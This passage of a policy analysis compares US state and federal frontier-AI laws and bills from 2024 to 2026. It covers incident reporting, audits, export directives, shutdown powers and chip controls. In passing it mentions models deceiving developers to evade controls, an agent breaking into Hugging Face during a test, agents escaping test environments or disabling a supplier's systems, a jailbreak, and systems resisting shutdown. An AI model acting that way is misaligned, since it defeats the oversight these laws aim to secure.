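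Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that doesn't file the required disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue for a large developer.

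Illinois's annual audit has no counterpart in the California or New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Fist and colleagues asked for the same rule on pay in 2023.

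The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. The company must give the auditor the documents needed for this, including unredacted ones, but the law does not specifically require it to let the auditor test the model. Idea 6 called for outside tests of the model, so the audit covers only part of that idea. The state can also see less than the auditor, because the company may remove trade secrets and security details from the copy it shares with officials. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full report on request.

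| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Auditors | Annual audit from 2026 | Company describes its use of outside evaluators | Same as SB 53 | Annual audit from 2028 |
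| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The table lists only the penalties for developers. The three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Each law would also let a developer satisfy the state's reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required audits.

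### A theft of weights on March 1, 2027

By March 2027, the reporting rules of all three states will be in force. If a developer discovered that month that an intruder had copied a frontier model's weights, but nobody had yet been hurt, it would not have to report the theft to any of them. Each law counts stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury."

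At 9 a.m. on April 20, the developer learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring patients. The deadlines run from that time.

| What the developer learns | SB 1047, if it had become law | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 9 a.m.: someone has stolen the weights | Report by March 6, 9 a.m. | No report | No report | No report |
| April 20, 9 a.m.: the stolen model has led to injuries | Already reported | Report by May 5 | Report by April 23, 9 a.m. | Report by April 23, 9 a.m. |
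| April 20, 9 a.m.: another attack threatens lives | Already reported | Tell an authority by April 21, 9 a.m. | Same | Same |

New York and Illinois might therefore learn of the theft 51 days after the developer did, and California 63 days after. SB 1047 covered any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so a developer whose model could help with such attacks would have had to report the theft in March, when officials could still have warned hospitals. If the thieves had used the model to steal $200 million and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report the incident to any of the three states, because the loss is also below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic.

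The definition of an incident matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. Idea 10 was meant to ensure that regulators heard about near misses, and theft of the weights is one of the clearest examples. The three laws do cover one kind of near miss, requiring a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no harm follows. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

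New York and Illinois changed the deadline when they copied SB 53 but kept the injury requirement, so the definition was not an oversight. California's legislature also had a wider definition available, since the whistleblower part of SB 53 counts thefts that lead to property damage. That definition only helps to decide which employees the law protects.

### Registered and voluntary auditors in California

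In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" that will assess AI systems under the direction of a state agency. The state will set requirements for the organizations' expertise, methods and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

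SB 813 sets no compute threshold or deadline for reporting incidents, and its assessments are voluntary for developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill described the verification organizations as "effectively super-auditors" who can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405 covers the auditors rather than frontier developers.

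California thus has rules about who can be trusted to examine a model, but it does not generally require frontier developers to have their models examined. Illinois does require this but has no registry of auditors. An Illinois developer could hire a firm from California's registry, which might help it show that the auditor was competent.

### Why some duties passed and others didn't

Publishing safety plans was the easiest duty to accept because the large companies already did it. SB 53's findings describe such frameworks as an industry best practice, and the only problem they identify is that some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. A company can use the system card it would have published anyway as its transparency report. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation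 "without freezing" the technology. Legislators could vote for a publication requirement without deciding how dangerous the models were, which had been the hardest question in the licensing dispute.

Incident reports also place little burden on companies, particularly since the legislatures limited them mostly to disasters, so a company will rarely have to file one. The laws also keep the reports out of public records.

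Audit requirements took longer to become law. An auditor needs a standard to check against, and the detailed frameworks that SB 53 made companies write could serve as one. The auditor can then report that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, without deciding whether the model is safe. Illinois also gave companies until 2028 to prepare. Both probably made audits easier to accept than they were in SB 1047, where an auditor would have had to assess whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

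Cluster checks are harder for a state to impose. A customer who dislikes California's rules can rent chips in Nevada, and the cloud company would have to pay to check thousands of customers who are doing nothing dangerous. Developers of popular models can't avoid state law as easily. New York's act applies to any frontier model operating in the state, and Dougherty reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" for the same reason.

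Liability threatened companies with unpredictable costs. A developer can budget for a $1 million fine, but not for the damages it might owe after a cyberattack on a power grid. The three laws leave existing rights to sue in place without clarifying them, so idea 11 has made little if any progress since 2023. New York's act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

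The omission of a shutdown requirement from later laws is harder to explain, because SB 1047 required only that companies be able to stop a model, which would have cost them much less than liability for its harms. Companies may have feared that a court would later fault them for not shutting a model down, and opponents could easily attack the requirement as a "kill switch." These explanations are inferences from the texts and the order in which the laws passed. The clearest direct evidence is from New York, where industry pressure preceded the cuts, but it doesn't show which duty companies objected to most.

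### The sponsors and the foundation's grantees

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of SB 1047's sponsors. In California, a bill's author is a legislator, but its sponsor can be an outside group that proposes it or campaigns for it. The Action Fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, received about $5.9 million from the two 2023 Open Philanthropy grants described earlier. It may still have been spending the second, its exit grant, while the legislature debated the bill.

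The sponsor and the grantee are connected, but this doesn't show that the foundation paid for the campaign. Both grants went to the charity before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and no known public record shows a grant for work on SB 1047. The bill's thresholds for models and clusters match those in Executive Order 14110, so its drafters could have taken them from there without having read Muehlhauser's list or any grantee's work.

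Less is known about the later laws. The foundation's leaders praised SB 53 but did not say whether they had funded anyone who worked on it. According to the Assembly committee, Fathom sponsored SB 813, several AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. None of the 14 grants examined earlier went to Fathom, though the table of grants was incomplete. No known public evidence shows that the foundation paid for the drafting of the New York or Illinois laws. Both follow SB 53 so closely that most of their text obviously came from California's legislature.

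## 2024 to 2026: federal export rules, voluntary testing and frontier AI bills

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law like the state laws on frontier models, although several members had proposed much stricter ones. Presidents and the Commerce Department acted more often, but their measures were easier to undo. One export rule lasted four months, and an order that took two models off the market lasted 18 days.

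### Licenses and export powers in the bills of 2024

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for "extreme" AI risks, which they limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Like Executive Order 14110, it used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to vet customers and report large purchases (a weaker form of idea 3). Developers would have to notify the government before training, secure their models against leaks (idea 5), and pass an evaluation to get a license before release (ideas 4 and 6).

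The license would come in tiers. A developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but to offer a more dangerous one only to vetted customers. The tiers dealt with a problem Muehlhauser had left open, since idea 1 would apparently forbid anyone to publish a model above the threshold. The senators did not propose requiring a license for training, so a company that gave notice and met the security standards could have kept a very dangerous model for its own use.

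On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine developers' tests and safeguards before release. The bill expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate. Open Philanthropy's leaders praised it later that year.

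The ENFORCE Act dealt with idea 1. Representative Michael McCaul and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2024 to give Commerce explicit authority to require export licenses for AI systems, which they thought existing law did not clearly cover. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it. In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule requiring such licenses without the new authority.

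### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the export regulations, which already covered advanced chips. It required a license to send the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published them) to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. As written, the rule matched idea 1, including its worldwide scope.

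The rule's exceptions let companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries export their model weights without a license to anywhere except countries under an arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. OpenAI could therefore have run its models in a French data center, although the rule attached security conditions to weights stored abroad, as in idea 5. The rule also tried to keep the largest clusters in countries where the chips were unlikely to be diverted or misused.

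The rule exempted all published weights, along with any closed model less powerful than the best published one. For example, it would cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only until another company published a better model. Guarding a model's weights does little good when anyone can download something stronger, but the exemption let whoever published the best weights, possibly a company outside the United States, determine how much the rule covered. Muehlhauser wanted to limit the spread of the most dangerous models, which would have required some control over publication too.

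The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. On May 13, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would publish the formal rescission in the Federal Register later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

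An agency can stop enforcing a regulation by press release, but the regulation stays on the books. As the law firm Pillsbury noted, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release itself counted as a "rule." If it did, the agency had to submit it to Congress, which could vote to overturn it.

### The Action Plan and two Senate bills of 2025

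In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for federal agencies. The plan supported research on interpreting and controlling AI systems (idea 7), government tests of frontier models for national security risks (idea 6), and better protection of AI companies against spies and hackers (ideas 5 and 8). It also recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips, one of the functions in idea 2. But it imposed no duties on developers, and it encouraged them to publish model weights, which idea 1 would have restricted.

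Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrats on two stronger bills that September. The first, with Richard Blumenthal, was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, a thousand times the Illinois fine for a missing disclosure statement.

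This is a strong version of idea 6, but it is weaker than a license. The bill requires developers to participate and hand over information, but it doesn't set a score that a model must reach. It leaves the question of whether officials should be able to refuse permission to the permanent oversight system that the department would later propose to Congress. The two senators' 2023 framework had called for licenses from the start.

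The second was the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley sponsored with Richard Durbin. It addresses idea 11 by treating AI systems as products, so that an injured person could sue the developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. The supplier in the earlier example, whose computers an AI agent had disabled while looking for cheaper parts, could then argue that the agent's design was defective. The supplier could rely on existing product liability law, though a court would still have to decide what counts as a safe design for an agent. Neither bill had become law by December 2026.

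### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, 2026. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reported. Trump told reporters he didn't like aspects of the order.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had spoken to him the night before, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which cites Politico. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government, that federal reviews might slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. But Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to sign the order and asked for more oversight of dangerous models.

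Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

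- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If a company plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government's 30 days run from September 1 to October 1, so officials could see the model two months before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days or none.

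The order takes up part of idea 6 by letting people outside the company test the model. Unlike idea 6, it allows developers to decline and has no provision for a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, the developer could still release it on schedule under this order. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the order itself excludes idea 4.

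The trigger also differs from the one in Executive Order 14110, which was based mainly on computing power. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test would cover a small model that had learned to hack by copying a larger one. But this test measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

The earlier draft, which Gizmodo published in full, was milder than its reputation. It was also voluntary and had the same clause against licensing. The main difference is that it allowed the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. If Sacks was worried that a voluntary system would become compulsory, the revision did little about that, since it kept the system. The shorter period does help companies that take part, because three months is a long delay in a market where rivals release new models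 every few weeks.

Other sections of the order touch on two more ideas. The order set up a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators can work with the government to find and fix software flaws, and told officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws. Both measures resemble idea 8, although they would protect software in general more than model weights. The order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is related to idea 11, which concerns what the developer owes the victim rather than how the user is punished.

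### A secret threshold and a public accord

The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models," according to Fortune (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague. The framework did not reassure people with that concern. The benchmark and the threshold for a covered model are both classified, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in August, after several technology companies came to Washington to review the draft. Observers had expected to read it because the order did not classify it.

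Keeping the test questions secret, as Fist and colleagues recommended in 2023, protects the test and prevents attackers from learning which abilities worry the government. There is less reason to hide the threshold, and even less to hide the terms of the framework. A company that can't see the threshold has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell how long a company that claims to cooperate has given the government access, or whether it shared its best model or an old one.

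On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The outside auditor makes the accord closer to idea 6 than the June order is, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Illinois law will require an audit from 2028.

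### An export control on two named models

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government showed that it could quickly stop a model without a licensing law. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

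Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm says the two products are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a smaller group.

The June order did not prevent any of this, because its licensing clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and the directive rested on the export control laws. The 2025 diffusion rule covered copies of the weights. The directive went further and stopped customers from using a model over the internet, including through the API, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. Muehlhauser had wanted to restrict API access "in some ways" under idea 1, though he was thinking of people training copies of a model on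 its answers.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone used it to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders had only the company's account.

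On June 30 Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison 2026). Cowen had asked in 2023 who would make the decisions under a licensing system and by what standard. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the decision and did not publish its standard. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

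### Five proposals for a power to stop models

Several members of Congress were also working on such a power. The table compares their proposals with a draft that Anthropic wrote itself.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | In a House committee |
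| Senate talks | The government, with a right to go to court | The model is unsafe | No published text in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, until a new agency exists | The model is too advanced | Introduced in both chambers |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage | Private draft |

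The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers the most ideas. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments (ideas 6 and 10), according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because a company may use a model for months before selling it, and neither the state laws nor the June order lets anyone interrupt that use.

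Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to idea 12 than any other federal bill has. He introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require companies to stay able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

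Muehlhauser had not decided who could declare an emergency, and California's SB 1047 would have left that to the developer. Lieu's bill gives the decision to an agency, but it might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests.

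The bill's financial thresholds leave a second gap. The bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and, where an operator offers it to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new system released in March 2027 until 2028, even if it sold well from the first day. The gap matters because people know least about a model in the months after its release. The details depend on whether regulators treat a new version as a new system.

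In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill for the most advanced models. It would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unlike reporting duties, this would let the government stop a release, but developers would not need approval beforehand as they would under licensing. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

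Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had canceled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. He also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal agency for AI risks. After that, developers would need federal authorization. The bill goes further than idea 4, because Muehlhauser would have let companies apply for a license immediately. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. A coding assistant that saves AI researchers time arguably has the first ability already, so the ban's reach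 depends heavily on how many of the criteria a system must meet.

Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington first.

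The June directive would probably have failed this test, at least on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. Anthropic had lost its main product for over two weeks, so it is unsurprising that it wanted a judge involved. Involving a judge causes delay, because even a fast judge needs evidence, and a model that is copying itself onto other computers would keep spreading before a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders suit that case better, but they also give a single official more room to stop a model for bad reasons.

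The rest of Anthropic's draft would require tests, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with Commerce. The company based the draft on a framework from June, which applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, a kind of company that California's SB 53 largely exempts.

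### Reports, lawsuits and the missing safe harbor

A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell applies idea 10, incident reporting, more broadly than the state laws do. Developers would promptly report losses of control over AI agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. An agent's escape from its test environment would seem to count even if staff stopped it before anyone was hurt. Representative Deborah Ross's bill would make it easier to report AI flaws voluntarily, and resembles the vulnerability disclosure schemes that Muehlhauser cited.

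Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents that hack into computers. Both bills are narrower than the AI LEAD Act but closer to Muehlhauser's emphasis in idea 11 on harm from models that carry out actions. The parts supplier in the example could sue both the manufacturer that used the agent and the company that made it.

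None of these federal measures is known to include an antitrust safe harbor (idea 9). The June order's clearinghouse lets companies exchange information about software flaws under government supervision, but the order does not protect them from antitrust suits. A president could not grant that protection alone, because private companies can also sue. Published descriptions of the 2026 bills do not mention a safe harbor either, though a summary could easily leave out a short antitrust clause. Politics may be part of the reason, since few legislators would want to explain to voters worried about AI companies why those companies should be exempt from antitrust law.

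### Federal law as a ceiling or a floor

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after the House had approved a ten-year version. That December Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An order can direct federal lawyers to challenge such laws, but it can't repeal them. Lieu's office responded that only Congress could preempt them.

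The main bills of 2026 again addressed federal limits on state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same areas, and the Senate negotiators also planned to override state laws.

These proposals would bar states from going beyond federal law. For example, New York's current act does not require developers to report thefts of a frontier model's weights that have not yet injured anyone. New York could add that requirement if federal law set only a minimum, but under these proposals it could not, even if the federal law had the same gap.

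Companies' argument that they need one set of rules instead of 50 is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier models, because the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text. The biggest difference is that Illinois requires audits, which the FRONTIER Act would also require. A ceiling would do more to stop future state laws than to simplify the existing ones.

In November Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Lieu also opposes preempting stronger state laws and is drafting a separate bill on audits, testing and disclosure.

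### Chip controls in the defense bill

The chip bills had better prospects in December than any bill on frontier models. Hardware export controls, which Muehlhauser left off his list, have changed a good deal since. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 sales to China.

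Congress wanted to go the other way. A 2025 proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers first call on AI chips before companies could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and got it removed from that year's defense bill, according to Eastland. In 2026 lawmakers tried again with three measures:

- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. This is a limited form of ideas 2 and 3.
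- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. The limit on remote use continues the know-your-customer proposals connected with idea 3.
- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

It is unclear how long the AI Overwatch Act's ban would last. On December 1, Lau and colleagues described it as permanent, but Eastland reported a few days later that it would last at least 18 months.

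Support grew in November, when the press and Congress examined Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on November 23. A week earlier, it had issued a rule to limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, so part of the AI Overwatch Act's purpose no longer required legislation.

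In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued against adding the bills to the defense act. He wanted Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Trump administration gave lawmakers feedback on the measures and added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, but had not endorsed the three bills as of early November.

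In early December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose consent was needed, agreed to attach all three. Congress had not yet passed the final defense bill when Eastland reported this, but it has passed one every year for the last half century. The location requirement could therefore become the first part of ideas 2 and 3 to enter a federal statute, though without the remote shutdown in idea 2 or the cluster licenses in idea 3.

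### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their congressional vote, according to Crowell & Moring. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than frontier models, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centers.

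Pending bills expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wanted his shutdown bill passed before then. If it isn't, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House, and he wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Some future committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI, which would take work away from their committees.

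Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill on frontier models would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each have a Republican co-author, but a compulsory license for frontier models would have to become law under Trump, who expressly declined to create one in his June order.
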